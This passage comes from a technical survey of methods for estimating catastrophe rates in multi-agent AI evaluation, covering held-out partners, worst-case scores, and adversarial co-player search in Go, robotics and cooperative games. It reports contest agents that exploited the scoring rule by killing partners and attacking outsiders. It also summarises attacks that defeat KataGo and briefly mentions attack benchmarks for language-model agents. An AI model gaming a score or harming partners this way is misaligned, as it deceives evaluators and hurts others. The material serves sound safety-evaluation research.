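| Universalization | Copies of a single tested agent | What happens if everyone behaves like this agent |

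The third mode can reveal hidden dependence between agents, even though it has no held-out partners. In a game about running chemical reactions, one group did well in training and in the other scenarios but badly in this mode, because some members had specialised and relied on the others to do the rest.

The score for a scenario is the per-capita return, which is the average expected payoff of the tested agents:

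R̄ = (1/m) × Σ cᵢ × E[Rᵢ],

summed over all players. Rᵢ is player i's payoff, cᵢ is 1 for a tested agent and 0 for a partner, and m is the number of tested agents. In the crisis game m is 1, so the score is the tested agent's own mean payoff. That is 5 against an ordinary partner and 0.96 × 5 + 0.04 × (−500) = −15.2 against a hair-trigger partner.

### How the partners are built

To build a partner, a designer decides how it should behave, for example "clean the river only if others are cleaning it", and then trains a bot with rewards for that behaviour. If a single reward isn't enough, the designer trains the bot to pursue several simple goals and writes a short script that switches between them when certain events occur. Each candidate then plays 10 to 30 episodes with other bots, and the designer rejects it if it doesn't behave as intended.

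The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes some of these partners, called "grim" bots, for an eight-player version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They start by cooperating, but the "hair-trigger" type defects in all future interactions once another player has defected against it. A second type does so after two defections, and one scenario mixes bots with thresholds from one to three. A visitor that defects once to see what happens may therefore lose a partner's cooperation for the rest of the episode.

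These bots share a name with the hair-trigger partners in the crisis game but behave differently. A grim bot retaliates every time, so a few episodes reveal what it does. The crisis game's hair-trigger partners cause mutual destruction in only 4% of episodes, so one of them would have a 29% chance of getting through 30 quality-control episodes without attacking. A designer who wants partners that are only occasionally dangerous should write the probability of attack into the script or check the bots over many more episodes.

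### Two readings of the same table

Testing produces one score per scenario, and Melting Pot's headline figure is the average of these scores. The lowest score is a worst-case figure that can be reported without running more episodes.

Suppose the evaluator of the crisis game tests an agent with 20 partners, one of them hair-trigger. The agent's mean welfare is 10 with each ordinary partner and −30.4 with the hair-trigger one, where the catastrophe rate is 4%. A more cautious agent might make early concessions in every crisis and get a welfare of 7 with every partner.

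| Score | Original agent | Cautious agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the 20 partners | 7.98 | 7 |
| Worst partner | −30.4 | 7 |
| Catastrophe rate with the worst partner | 4% | 0% |

The two readings can also conflict in real tests. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) reports both for three of Agapiou and colleagues' baseline agents in a cooking game.

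| Baseline agent | Average over scenarios | Worst scenario |
|---|---|---|
| OPRE | 102 | 15 |
| ACB | 82 | 0 |
| V-MPO | 79 | 36 |

V-MPO has the lowest average but the best worst case.

The worst-partner score doesn't depend on how common the worst partner is. It is −30.4 whether hair-trigger partners make up one in twenty of the population or one in a million, so it can't replace the catastrophe rate. It is useful when nobody knows how common each type of partner is.

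Before taking the minimum score, the evaluator should check what the scores measure. Melting Pot's per-capita return ignores the partners' payoffs, so agents that conquer their partners can score as well as agents that keep the peace. To measure joint catastrophes, the evaluator should use social welfare or the catastrophe rate instead.

Rescaling can also distort the minimum. Agapiou and colleagues convert the scores in each scenario to a scale on which the worst agent in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1. In the game Coins, an agent that acted at random did so badly that the rescaled scores of all the others looked good, although none had learned to cooperate. An agent's lowest rescaled score identifies the scenario in which it trails the others in the comparison most, but little may be at stake in that scenario.

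### The 2023 contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest public use of the protocol, a contest in which teams submitted agents for four games with 7 to 16 players. Teams could practise on 22 public scenarios, and the organisers kept another 51 for the final evaluation. Twenty-three teams took part in that evaluation, and most submissions played 80 episodes in each scenario, or 4,080 in total. The organisers ranked teams by their average rescaled per-capita return, and eight teams scored higher than the best earlier baseline.

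The averages hid serious weaknesses. The top two teams excelled in some games and did very badly in others. The winning team had written fixed rules for each game instead of training its agents, and its entry was the worst at the Prisoner's Dilemma game among the eight submissions that the organisers analysed in detail.

Teams with high scores also often left their partners with low payoffs. In a game about claiming territory, the winning team's agents began with a fixed sequence of moves to recognise each other, and attacked any neighbour who didn't perform it. The organisers also describe a video in which two tested agents kill the only partner in the game and then share the territory. The scoring rule encouraged this because it didn't count the partner's loss.

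To check whether a few unusual episodes had decided the ranking, the organisers recalculated it with the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the episodes and averages the rest. The ranking stayed the same, although the scores were closer together. The interquartile mean is reasonable for comparing typical performance, but it removes the episodes that matter for rare catastrophes. In the crisis game, it equals 10 for any catastrophe rate below 25%, so an agent that met only hair-trigger partners would still get a perfect score.

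Trivedi and colleagues acknowledged that they had assumed trained agents wouldn't exploit the distinction between tested agents and partners, and that they had not considered hand-written rules. They thought that ranking teams separately on each game would have prevented any team from winning by doing well on only a few, and that using several measures of welfare would have discouraged antisocial behaviour. They also suspected that the held-out scenarios were too similar to the public ones. Twelve of the 51 held-out scenarios had also appeared in a ten-day practice round, where teams saw their scores and could adjust their agents before the final test.

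The harm to partners was measurable from the start. Leibo and colleagues had proposed the partners' average payoff as a secondary measure in 2021, and it can be calculated from the same episodes. The contest's main problem was that this figure didn't affect the ranking.

### What the top entries were good at

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalysed the contest results to find out which social abilities the submissions had. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the abilities it demanded, such as reciprocity or following local conventions. Tešić and colleagues used seven of these labels and modelled a submission's expected score in a scenario as a product of seven factors, one per ability:

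factor for ability j = θⱼ if the scenario demands it, and ρ if it does not.

Here θⱼ is the estimated probability that the submission has ability j, and ρ, the "base chance", measures how well the submission does when the ability isn't needed. Because the factors are multiplied, strength in one ability can't make up for the lack of another.

The top submissions had a higher base chance, while some lower-ranked ones were better at reciprocity and following conventions. Tešić and colleagues conclude that leading teams may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios that didn't reward cooperation. This would be a weakness of averaging, because high scores in easy scenarios can offset failures in difficult ones, whereas they can't raise a team's worst-scenario score.

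The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive. Some abilities were needed in only a few scenarios, and the model didn't account for differences between the four games. Since the top teams did much better in some games than others, their high base chance may partly reflect which games they had mastered.

The contest's successor tested agents based on language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes its five text-based settings, which include haggling and a labour dispute. The contest again used held-out scenarios and had resident and visitor modes. Agents struggled most where they had to persuade others or enforce norms. The organisers ranked the agents with Elo ratings, a chess system based on pairwise comparisons, and the top five then played each other to decide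 the winner. This design is even less suited to finding rare disasters, because Elo ratings ignore how much better one agent did than another in each comparison, and a final among the five strongest agents excludes the partners most likely to cause trouble.

### Why the lowest score is usually too low

Each score in the table is an estimate, and the lowest of many estimates tends to be too low. Suppose an agent is equally good in all 51 scenarios and the errors are independent and normally distributed. On average, the lowest measured score will then be about 2.3 standard errors below the true score. An evaluator could easily mistake this gap for a weakness against a particular partner.

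van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, analyses the same problem for the highest of several averages, and the results carry over to the lowest with the signs reversed. The lowest average is never too high in expectation. It is too low unless the truly worst partner is certain to get the lowest score, or to tie for it. If all scenarios have the same standard error, the bias can reach √(M − 1) standard errors for M scenarios, or about 7 for 51.

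Catastrophes make the bias larger than the usual 2.3 standard errors because a single one can greatly lower a partner's measured average. Suppose each of 51 partners has a catastrophe rate of 0.2%, and the evaluator runs 80 episodes with each. The true mean welfare is 7.98 with every partner, but the lowest measured mean is −8.6 on average, which is 3.3 standard errors too low. The measured catastrophe rate for that partner averages 1.8%, about nine times the true rate.

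The standard correction is to use the first set of episodes only to choose the worst partner, then run new episodes with that partner and report the new average. Bad luck in the first set doesn't carry over to the second. This works perfectly when all partners are equally dangerous. Otherwise, the evaluator sometimes picks the wrong partner, and the result makes the worst case look better than it is.

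| Partners tested | True worst mean welfare | Average of the lowest score | Average after retesting the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 equally dangerous partners, 80 episodes each | 7.98 | −8.6 | 7.98 |
| 19 ordinary and one hair-trigger, 80 episodes each | −30.4 | −30.4 | −28.9 |
| 19 ordinary and one hair-trigger, 20 episodes each | −30.4 | −30.4 | −13.4 |

The lowest score is unbiased in the second and third rows because ordinary partners never cause a catastrophe, so none can score below the hair-trigger partner. Retesting is biased in those rows because the hair-trigger partner may cause no catastrophe in the first set. All 20 partners then tie, and the evaluator has to pick one at random. With 20 episodes per partner, this tie happens 44% of the time.

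Van Hasselt shows that no estimator is unbiased in general, and that retesting can produce a larger error than it removes. The direction of the error also matters to a safety evaluator, because the plain minimum tends to cause false alarms and retesting tends to give false reassurance. A sensible compromise is to report both figures and to retest several of the lowest-scoring partners instead of just one. If the evaluator retests five equally dangerous partners and the errors are roughly normal, the lowest new score is, on average, only about 1.2 standard errors too low.

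The estimate is still noisy after the bias is removed. With 80 episodes, the standard error of mean welfare against the hair-trigger partner is 22 points, so a typical result could be anywhere from about −52 to −8. If no partner causes a catastrophe in its 80 episodes, the 3.7% upper bound calculated earlier for a single partner also applies to the worst of the 51.

### When a low quantile is better

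The minimum also depends on how many partners the evaluator tests. If an agent does equally well with every partner and measurement errors are normally distributed, the minimum is on average about 1.9 standard errors too low with 20 partners, 2.3 with 51 and 2.8 with 250. Even without noise, adding partners can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged. An agent may therefore look worse than its rival only because it was tested against more partners.

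A low quantile, such as the 10th percentile of scores across partners, is less sensitive to the size of the test than the worst score is. As the evaluator adds randomly drawn partners, the 10th percentile settles on a fixed value, the score that the agent falls below with one partner in ten. It also depends less on a single unlucky result, but it is still biased downward. If the agent's true score were the same in all 51 scenarios of a test, the fifth-lowest measured score would be about 1.3 standard errors too low.

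The quantile is better when the partners are a random sample and the evaluator wants to describe the population they came from, while the minimum is better for a fixed set in which every partner matters. A quantile can also miss the danger. In the crisis game, hair-trigger partners make up 5% of the population, so the score at the 10% quantile is 10, the same as it would be without them.

### Training against the worst mix

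Villin and colleagues use the worst-partner score as a goal for training. Their subject is ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent has to work with unfamiliar teammates without any prior agreement. Developers usually train such an agent against a set of partners with equal weights, which optimises its average. Villin and colleagues let an adversary choose the weights:

maximise over agents π the minimum over weights β of Σ β(σ) × U(π, σ).

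U(π, σ) is the agent's score in scenario σ, and β(σ) is the weight on that scenario. For any agent, the adversary does best by putting all the weight on the scenario with the lowest score, so the inner minimum equals the worst-scenario score. The training algorithm approaches the solution in small steps. It shifts weight towards scenarios where the agent currently does badly, then improves the agent on the new mix.

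Some partners may be impossible to work with. If an adversary put all the weight on them, the agent would learn nothing. Villin and colleagues therefore also tried regret, measured against the best score any agent could achieve in the same scenario. If no agent could do better than −30.4 against a hair-trigger partner, an agent that scored −30.4 would have zero regret there. Regret is also useful in evaluation, because it separates the tested agent's mistakes from danger that no agent could avoid. However, it needs an estimate of the best possible score for every partner, which usually requires training a new agent against each one.

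In the cooking game, the agent trained with adversarial weights had a worst score of 225 on Melting Pot's own scenarios, compared with 106 for an agent trained with equal weights. Its average was also higher, at 274 against 172. Villin and colleagues suggest that the changing weights acted as a curriculum that sped up learning. These results come from three training runs per method, in a game where both cooks receive the same reward for each dish.

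The result in a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma raises more concern about conflict. The adversary put its weight on a partner that always defects, so the agent learned mostly to defect and hardly learned how to respond to cooperation. Its worst score was 3, the total from mutual defection in all three rounds, compared with 2 for an agent trained with equal weight on every partner. But its largest regret was 9, compared with 5 for the other agent, because it missed chances to score higher with friendlier partners. In a crisis, an agent prepared only for the most hostile partner might start conflicts that a more trusting agent would avoid. Training on social welfare instead of the agent's own payoff could reduce this risk, but Villin and colleagues did not test it in games of conflict.

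### Partners nobody thought to build

A worst-partner score covers only the partners in the test. If the designer builds grim bots with thresholds from one to three, the lowest score doesn't show how the agent would do against a partner that misreads a concession as a trick. Drawing partners at random from a real population helps if one exists, but designers often invent the partners because the agent isn't in use yet.

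In Villin and colleagues' cooking experiments, the worst score depended heavily on the set of partners. The adversarially trained agent's worst score was 225 with the ten partners used in training, but only 66 with ten new ones built by the same procedure from a different random seed. The new partners may simply have been harder to work with, since the agent's largest regret was 266 with both sets. An evaluator who reported 225 as a floor on the agent's performance would still have been badly wrong about the new partners.

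They also prove a guarantee for new partners that behave almost like those in the test. If the action probabilities of every new partner are within a distance ε of a tested one, the agent's score changes by less than

ε × T² × ρ / 2,

where T is the number of turns and ρ is the largest payoff, positive or negative, in a single turn. The distance is the total change in action probabilities, in whichever situation that total is largest.

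This guarantee is too weak to be useful for catastrophes. A partner can behave almost exactly like an ordinary one and still be much more dangerous. Suppose a new partner differs from an ordinary one in a single situation, where it launches an attack 4% of the time instead of never. The probability of an attack rises by 0.04 and the total probability of the alternatives falls by 0.04, so the distance between the partners is 0.08. In a 40-turn crisis where mutual destruction loses the agent 500 points, the formula allows its payoff to change by 32,000 points. The payoff can only vary by 505 points, so the guarantee doesn't rule out any possible change.

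An evaluator can make the set of test partners less arbitrary by listing the ways partners could differ, such as patience, honesty and response to accidents, then building partners at the extremes of each trait and with different combinations of traits. The report should describe the set next to the score, for example "worst of 51 scripted partners, none of which could communicate". An evaluator can also have an optimiser search for harmful partners, which relies less on the designer's imagination.

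### Varying the mix in large groups

In a large group, the danger may come from the proportion of each kind of partner rather than from any one kind. Resident and visitor modes test only a few proportions. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested mixtures ranging from entirely selfish to entirely cooperative, in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256.

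Willis and colleagues asked three language models to write "collective" and "selfish" strategies for three games. Each model described a strategy in words and then turned it into a program. The programs ran without further calls to the model, which made games with hundreds of players practical. For each model and game, they ran 200 games per mixture of collective and selfish strategies, drawing new strategies each time, and measured total welfare on a scale from the game's minimum (0%) to its maximum (100%).

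The share of collective strategies at which welfare collapsed depended on both the model and the game. In a public goods game, welfare collapsed for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini when that share fell to around 40%, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did well even in entirely selfish groups. In a game about sharing a renewable resource, Gemini did well with every mixture in groups of four, but in groups of 64 it reached only about 50% of the possible welfare even when every strategy was collective. Testing only small groups would have missed this failure, and testing only a single mixture could have missed the collapse in the public goods game.

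The mixture of partners can also change after deployment. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users with higher payoffs. When these users' agents played in groups of 64, selfish strategies took over and average welfare ended at 4%, 23% and 15% in the three games. In groups of four, it ended at 65%, 57% and 91%. The simulation leaves out communication, reputation and the cost of switching, so these figures are not forecasts. But they suggest that the mixture at launch may be a poor guide to the later one, which is a reason to report results for a range of mixtures.

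Willis and colleagues report mean welfare for each mixture, so their curves can hide rare collapses. The resource game has a natural joint catastrophe. If every player takes the maximum in the same round, the stock falls to zero and never recovers. Counting the games in which this happened would give a catastrophe rate for each mixture. But with only 200 games per mixture, the true rate could be as high as 1.5% even if no catastrophe was observed.

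## Searching for the co-player that brings about the worst outcome

An evaluator can use an optimiser, instead of scripted partners, to search for the co-player that does the most damage. This can expose a flaw that wouldn't show up in thousands of ordinary episodes. But in games where both sides can lose, the search may return a co-player so destructive that no agent could cope with it, and the evaluator then learns nothing about the tested agent.

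### Freezing the tested agent

The procedure has four steps:

1. Freeze the tested agent, so that it stops learning.
2. Choose an objective for the co-player, such as making the tested agent's payoff as low as possible.
3. Train the co-player on that objective over many episodes against the frozen agent.
4. Freeze the co-player as well, and run new episodes to measure how bad the outcome is.

Freezing the tested agent turns a two-player game into an ordinary learning problem for one player. If T(s, a, b) is the next state when the co-player does a and the tested agent does b in state s, the co-player faces

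T′(s, a) = T(s, a, b), with b drawn from the tested agent's fixed policy.

The evaluator doesn't need to know T or have access to the tested agent's internals, because the co-player can learn by playing. The new episodes in step 4 remove the same bias that affects the lowest score over many held-out partners.

### Early results in robot games and Go

The method goes back to *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019), which applied it to simulated robots in zero-sum games. In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of episodes. The adversarial blocker won 86%, despite having less than 3% as much training as the runner. It stayed on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time, so the blocker had been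 winning by confusing it. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the confusion, since blockers that lay still or moved at random won less than 1% of episodes.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) extended the result to KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. The adversary won over 97% of its games against KataGo, but the thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out that amateurs easily beat the adversary. A co-player can therefore make one agent fail badly without being a threat to others.

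Defences have since stopped particular attacks without removing the weakness. Gleave and colleagues trained the runner further against the adversarial blocker, whose success rate fell to about 10%. A new search then found blockers that won at least as often as the original, this time by tripping the runner. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences for Go:

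- KataGo's developer added positions from the attack to its training, and the original adversary never won again. More training against the defended program raised that adversary's win rate from 0% to 92%, using 8% as much computation as the defence.
- The researchers alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. A newly trained adversary beat the final program in 81% of games when the program used 512 steps of search per move. At 4,096 steps the figure was only 4%, according to the project's page on *Iterated adversarial training*, but a different adversary won 42% of games even at 65,536.
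- They replaced the type of neural network, and the same class of attack still worked.

*Beyond the Board*, a summary of the project, reports that the defences did increase the computation needed to find new attacks on KataGo. Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024) had similar results in *SUB-PLAY* for games between teams, where retraining was insufficient and two other defences helped only moderately.

### Three objectives

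In a zero-sum game, the co-player's objective is obvious, because the tested agent loses whatever the co-player gains. When both sides can lose, the evaluator has to choose the objective. Suppose a search in the crisis game finds three co-players. A conqueror ruins the tested agent in 10% of episodes and keeps its own payoff of 5. An obstructor turns every crisis into a standoff in which each side loses 30. A hair-trigger partner causes mutual destruction in 4% of episodes, as before.

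| Co-player | Tested agent's mean payoff | Mean welfare | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conqueror | **−45.5** | −40.5 | 0% |
| Obstructor | −30 | **−60** | 0% |
| Hair-trigger | −15.2 | −30.4 | **4%** |

Bold marks the worst value in each column. Each objective selects a different co-player, and only a search that maximises the catastrophe rate finds the one that causes joint catastrophes.

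That objective is also the hardest to optimise, because the search gets no signal until a catastrophe occurs. The evaluator can use a severity score to guide the search and then report the catastrophe rate of the co-player the search finds.

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies an attacker whose objective is to raise a team's shared safety cost by controlling some of its members. It shows that if the team is already at its safety limit, the other members' best response includes some effort to bring the cost back down. A frozen agent will make this effort only if its policy already includes it.

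In social dilemmas, where each agent gains by defecting but everyone loses if all do, a co-player may need to do very little harm itself, because it can provoke cooperative agents, such as Melting Pot's "grim" bots, into retaliating against each other.

### Self-sabotage

If the rules allow either side to launch without provocation, all three objectives lead to the same co-player, which launches immediately. The tested agent gets −500, welfare is −1,000 and the catastrophe rate is 100%. Any other agent would get the same result.

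When the search produces a co-player that acts against its own interests in the game, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) call this self-sabotage in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*. Gleave and colleagues had avoided the problem by studying only zero-sum games, noting that even the best policy may be exploitable in collaborative settings such as driving.

Lauffer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small game in which both players receive the same payoff. The tested agent chooses a row, and the co-player chooses a column.

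| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An unrestricted search always chooses E, whatever the tested agent does. Lauffer and colleagues therefore require the co-player to be rational, which they define as playing a best response to at least one policy its partner might have. C is the best response to A, and D is the best response to B, but E is never a best response.

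If the tested agent always plays A, the restricted search chooses D, and the payoff falls from 1 to 0. This reveals a real weakness, because the agent would have got 1 by playing B. An agent that plays A and B equally often gets 0.5 on average against any rational co-player, the highest average it can guarantee.

### How Rational Policy Gradient works

In a larger game, nobody can list every policy and check which ones are best responses. Rational Policy Gradient (RPG) instead gives the co-player a training partner called a manipulator. The co-player tries only to maximise its own payoff with the manipulator, while the manipulator tries to make the co-player learn habits that work badly with the tested agent. Each round of training works as follows:

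1. A copy of the co-player takes one or more learning steps towards a best response to the manipulator.
2. This updated copy plays the frozen tested agent, and the algorithm records the tested agent's payoff.
3. The algorithm works out how a change in the manipulator would have altered the copy's learning, and adjusts the manipulator to push the tested agent's payoff down.
4. The real co-player takes a learning step with the adjusted manipulator.

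After training, the evaluator discards the manipulator and keeps the co-player. The co-player also spends a small part of its training trying to do well with the tested agent. Otherwise, the manipulator could succeed just by leaving the co-player unprepared for any other partner.

In a cooking game, an agent trained with copies of itself (self-play) scored 240 when paired with another copy. RPG found a co-player with which the agent scored 4.6. The agent played as if both cooks would move clockwise around the kitchen, but the co-player moved anticlockwise, so each waited for the other to get out of the way. A cook that moves anticlockwise plays well with a partner that does the same.

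Lauffer and colleagues also compared searches in a game where two agents collect coins and score when their colours match. The agents could not see each other's positions.

| How the tested agent was trained | Score in training | Unrestricted search | RPG, minimising payoff | RPG, maximising regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| With RPG, for diverse strategies | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
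| Against payoff-minimising RPG co-players | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Against regret-maximising RPG co-players | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The unrestricted search found a co-player that collected no coins, which reduced every agent's score to zero, so it could not rank the agents. The search that maximised regret did distinguish between them, and the agents trained against adversarial RPG co-players performed much better than the self-play agent.

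RPG is not guaranteed to find truly rational co-players, and in one set of experiments adding manipulators made training about three times slower. Most of the tests were in cooperative games, so applying RPG to conflicts is largely extrapolation. Lauffer and colleagues also tested Chicken as a small matrix game, and the search found the same co-player with or without RPG, one that drives straight on. Driving straight on counts as rational because it is the best response to a driver who swerves. Rational co-players can therefore still cause joint catastrophes, but a crash in this game reveals a flaw in the tested agent, which would have lost 1 by swerving instead of 10 by crashing.

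### Other restrictions on the co-player

To compare restrictions, suppose the co-player in the crisis game can wait, bluff or launch. The tested agent can respond to a bluff by holding back or striking. Each cell gives the tested agent's payoff and then the co-player's.

| Tested agent's response to a bluff | Co-player waits | Co-player bluffs | Co-player launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 5, 5 | 0, 10 | −500, −500 |
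| Strikes | 5, 5 | −500, −500 | −500, −500 |

The frozen agent holds back 96% of the time and strikes 4%. Regret here is the gap between the welfare it achieves with a co-player and the highest welfare any agent could achieve with that same co-player.

| Co-player's action | Co-player's mean payoff | Mean welfare | Catastrophe rate | Best achievable welfare | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 5 | 10 | 0% | 10 | 0 |
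| Bluff | −10.4 | −30.4 | 4% | 10 | 40.4 |
| Launch | −500 | −1,000 | 100% | −1,000 | 0 |

An unrestricted search finds the co-player that launches. RPG's rationality rule excludes that co-player, so the search finds the one that bluffs, which is the best response to an agent that always holds back. Maximising regret also finds the bluffing co-player, because the tested agent could have avoided the catastrophe by holding back, but no agent could have avoided the launch.

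The evaluator might require the co-player to do at least as well against the tested agent as it would by waiting. Bluffing earns −10.4 and waiting earns 5, so bluffing fails this test and the search reports no danger. If the tested agent struck only 0.5% of the time, bluffing would earn 7.45 and pass. The search therefore finds the flaw in the safer agent but misses it in the more dangerous one. The rule is suitable for modelling attackers who know the tested agent well, but a real partner may bluff without knowing how the agent will respond.

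What counts as profit also depends on whose payoffs the evaluator includes. *Rational Adversaries and the Maintenance of Fragility* (2025) models an outsider who gains whatever two players lose by failing to cooperate. Mutual destruction in the crisis game would be worth 1,010 to the outsider by that formula, and a co-player under the outsider's control would have a good reason to launch.

The search can also be limited to behaviour like that of real partners. One way, which Lauffer and colleagues mention in discussing related work, is to search only among partners that a generative model can produce. If the model's training records include bluffs but no launches, the search returns a bluff. If they include neither, it finds nothing. The results are realistic, but the search may miss the unfamiliar behaviour it was meant to find.

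*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024) used regret to test TiZero, a football-playing system, by searching for difficult starting positions instead of training a new co-player. In around 90% of the positions it found, a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero, so most of these failures were avoidable.

The choice between payoff and regret also matters when the search is part of training. In the three-round Prisoner's Dilemma of Villin and colleagues, an agent trained to minimise its largest regret had a largest regret of 3.8, compared with 9 for the agent trained to maximise its worst score. The regret-trained agent's worst score was somewhat lower, at 2.3 instead of 3.

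### Where regret and rationality fall short

A search that maximises regret can select a co-player with which every agent does badly. Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in their paper on *ROTATE*, a method for training agents to work with unfamiliar teammates. Every agent scores 5 with co-player X, but with co-player Y an agent scores 1 if it picks the right action and 0 if it doesn't. Regret is always zero with X, so the search chooses Y if the agent ever picks the wrong action.

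The same could happen in the crisis game. A co-player might cause mutual destruction in 95% of episodes with the tested agent and in 90% with the best possible agent. The avoidable 5 percentage points would give a regret of 50.5, more than the bluffer's 40.4. An evaluator who reported only the 95% would blame the tested agent for a mostly unavoidable danger.

Wang, Nativi and colleagues reduce this problem by adding λ times the best achievable score to the objective. X then gets 5λ and Y gets at most 1 + λ, so the search selects X whenever λ is above 0.25. The added term is useful for training, where an agent learns little from hopeless partners. In an evaluation, it could hide a small but real mistake, so it may be better to leave the objective unchanged and report the best achievable score next to the regret.

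A more subtle form of sabotage is for the co-player to launch unless the tested agent opens with an arbitrary signal, like a password. An agent that knew the signal could keep the peace, so regret is very high. The co-player may even count as rational, because its behaviour can be a best response to a partner that strikes whenever the co-player bluffs and always gives the signal, so that the launch never happens.

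Wang, Nativi and colleagues close this loophole by measuring regret and the best achievable score from states reached during play, as well as from the start. Once the co-player has decided to launch, no replacement for the tested agent could do well, and the objective penalises the co-player for that. They tested this in a five-round game where either player could end the episode at a loss to both. When the search maximised regret from the start only, the co-player was almost certain to sabotage in over a third of the 341 possible situations. With the new objective, the probability of sabotage was close to zero in all of them.

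### What a successful search proves

Finding a catastrophe proves that the tested agent can be part of one. If the evaluator then runs 400 new episodes with the bluffing co-player and 16 end in mutual destruction, the estimated catastrophe rate with that co-player is 4%, and the exact 95% interval starts at about 2.3%. The rate with the worst possible co-player must be at least as high as the rate with this one, and a better search might find a worse one. Gleave and colleagues likewise describe their method as giving a lower bound on how exploitable an agent is.

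The amount of evidence needed depends on the claim. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that searches for attacks on language-model agents, gives no confidence intervals, partly because one success is enough to show that a defence can fail. That is reasonable for a claim about what is possible, but an evaluator who reports a rate needs repeated episodes.

Like a worst-partner score, a search result gives no probability of a catastrophe in deployment until the evaluator knows how common such partners are.

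### What a failed search leaves open

If the search finds no catastrophe, the evaluator knows only that this search failed with this budget. The rule of three doesn't apply, because the candidates the optimiser tried are not a random sample of the partners the agent will meet.

Searches for a harmful co-player often fail for reasons unrelated to the tested agent's safety. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds of attack and defence, three intermediate versions of the Go program looked fairly robust against the adversaries trained to beat them. The final adversary beat all three, and the researchers concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training. In the coin game, the search that minimised payoff left the self-play agent with a score of 0.96, but the search that maximised regret lowered it to 0.16.

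An evaluator should therefore run several searches with different objectives and starting points. *GPT-Red* (2026), which trains a language model to attack others, reports that attackers trained against a fixed defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks and did worse against defenders they had not trained with. Training against many defenders encouraged the attacker to look for each one's weakness. The evaluator should also repeat the search after any fix, because both the robot and the Go experiments produced agents that beat the old adversary but lost to a new one.

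The evaluator could also test the search itself by training a version of the tested agent with a known flaw, such as striking after one rare sequence of moves, and counting how often the search finds it. If the search misses most planted flaws, finding nothing in the real agent provides little reassurance. Even a high success rate is evidence only about flaws similar to the planted ones.

A report of a failed search should state the objective, any restrictions on the co-player, the number of training runs and the number of episodes in each.

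### From a found co-player to a probability

A co-player found by search can show the evaluator which encounters to oversample. Suppose that 1% of real partners bluff, that 4% of episodes with them end in mutual destruction, and that the other partners never cause a catastrophe. The overall rate is 0.04%. If the evaluator uses bluffers in half the episodes and reweights the results to match their real share, it needs about 4,900 episodes to estimate the rate with a standard error of 10% of its value, compared with about 250,000 under plain sampling.

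The 1% is difficult to estimate because no real partner will have exactly the policy that the optimiser produced, so the frequency of that policy is practically zero. The evaluator has to describe the dangerous behaviour more generally, such as "bluffs early in a crisis", and estimate how many real partners fit that description. The test should then use a sample of those partners instead of the optimised one, which is probably more dangerous than most of them. If ordinary bluffers cause mutual destruction in only 1% of episodes, the overall rate is 0.01% instead of 0.04%.

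If nobody knows how common bluffers are, the evaluator can calculate how common they would have to be to matter. If the catastrophe rate against each bluffer is 4%, the overall rate stays below 0.001% only if fewer than one in 4,000 partners is a bluffer. A reader who knows something about the deployment may be able to judge whether bluffers are likely to be that rare.

Even a well-measured share of partners that cause a catastrophe can change once people learn about the weakness. A human expert reproduced the attacks that Tseng and colleagues found in Go. If someone stands to gain from a catastrophe, these rare partners could become common.

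## Writing up and comparing results

A plain count, a held-out test and a search can give very different catastrophe rates for the same agent, so readers need to know what each rate measures and how the evaluator got it before they can use it.

### A model report

The table below is a complete report on the tested agent in the crisis game (system A). The evaluator ran 10,000 plain episodes and saw 20 catastrophes, which happened to be the expected number. The evaluator then ran separate tests for the worst partner and the search.

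| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Mutual destruction: both agents end with −200 or less |
| Reference distribution | A new random partner for every episode, 5% of them hair-trigger; one crisis scenario in one wording; a new seed each time |
| Count | 20 in 10,000 episodes, or 0.2% (95% interval 0.12% to 0.31%); no unfinished episodes |
| Welfare | Mean 7.98; CVaR −10.2 at 10%, −192 at 1% and −1,000 at 0.1% |
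| Worst partner | 4% (16 of 400 new episodes); worst of 20 scripted partners, chosen after 80 episodes with each |
| Search | Objective: highest catastrophe rate, by a co-player that may not launch first. Budget: 5 training runs of 50,000 episodes. Worst co-player found: 4% (40 of 1,000 new episodes) |
| Cause | 5 chosen and 15 accidental, with a simulated accident probability of 1% per turn |
| Access | The evaluator could query the agent but not inspect its internals; the developer could not veto or edit the report |

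Readers need the first line to tell whether the 0.2% includes conquests, and the second to recalculate the rate for a different mix of partners.

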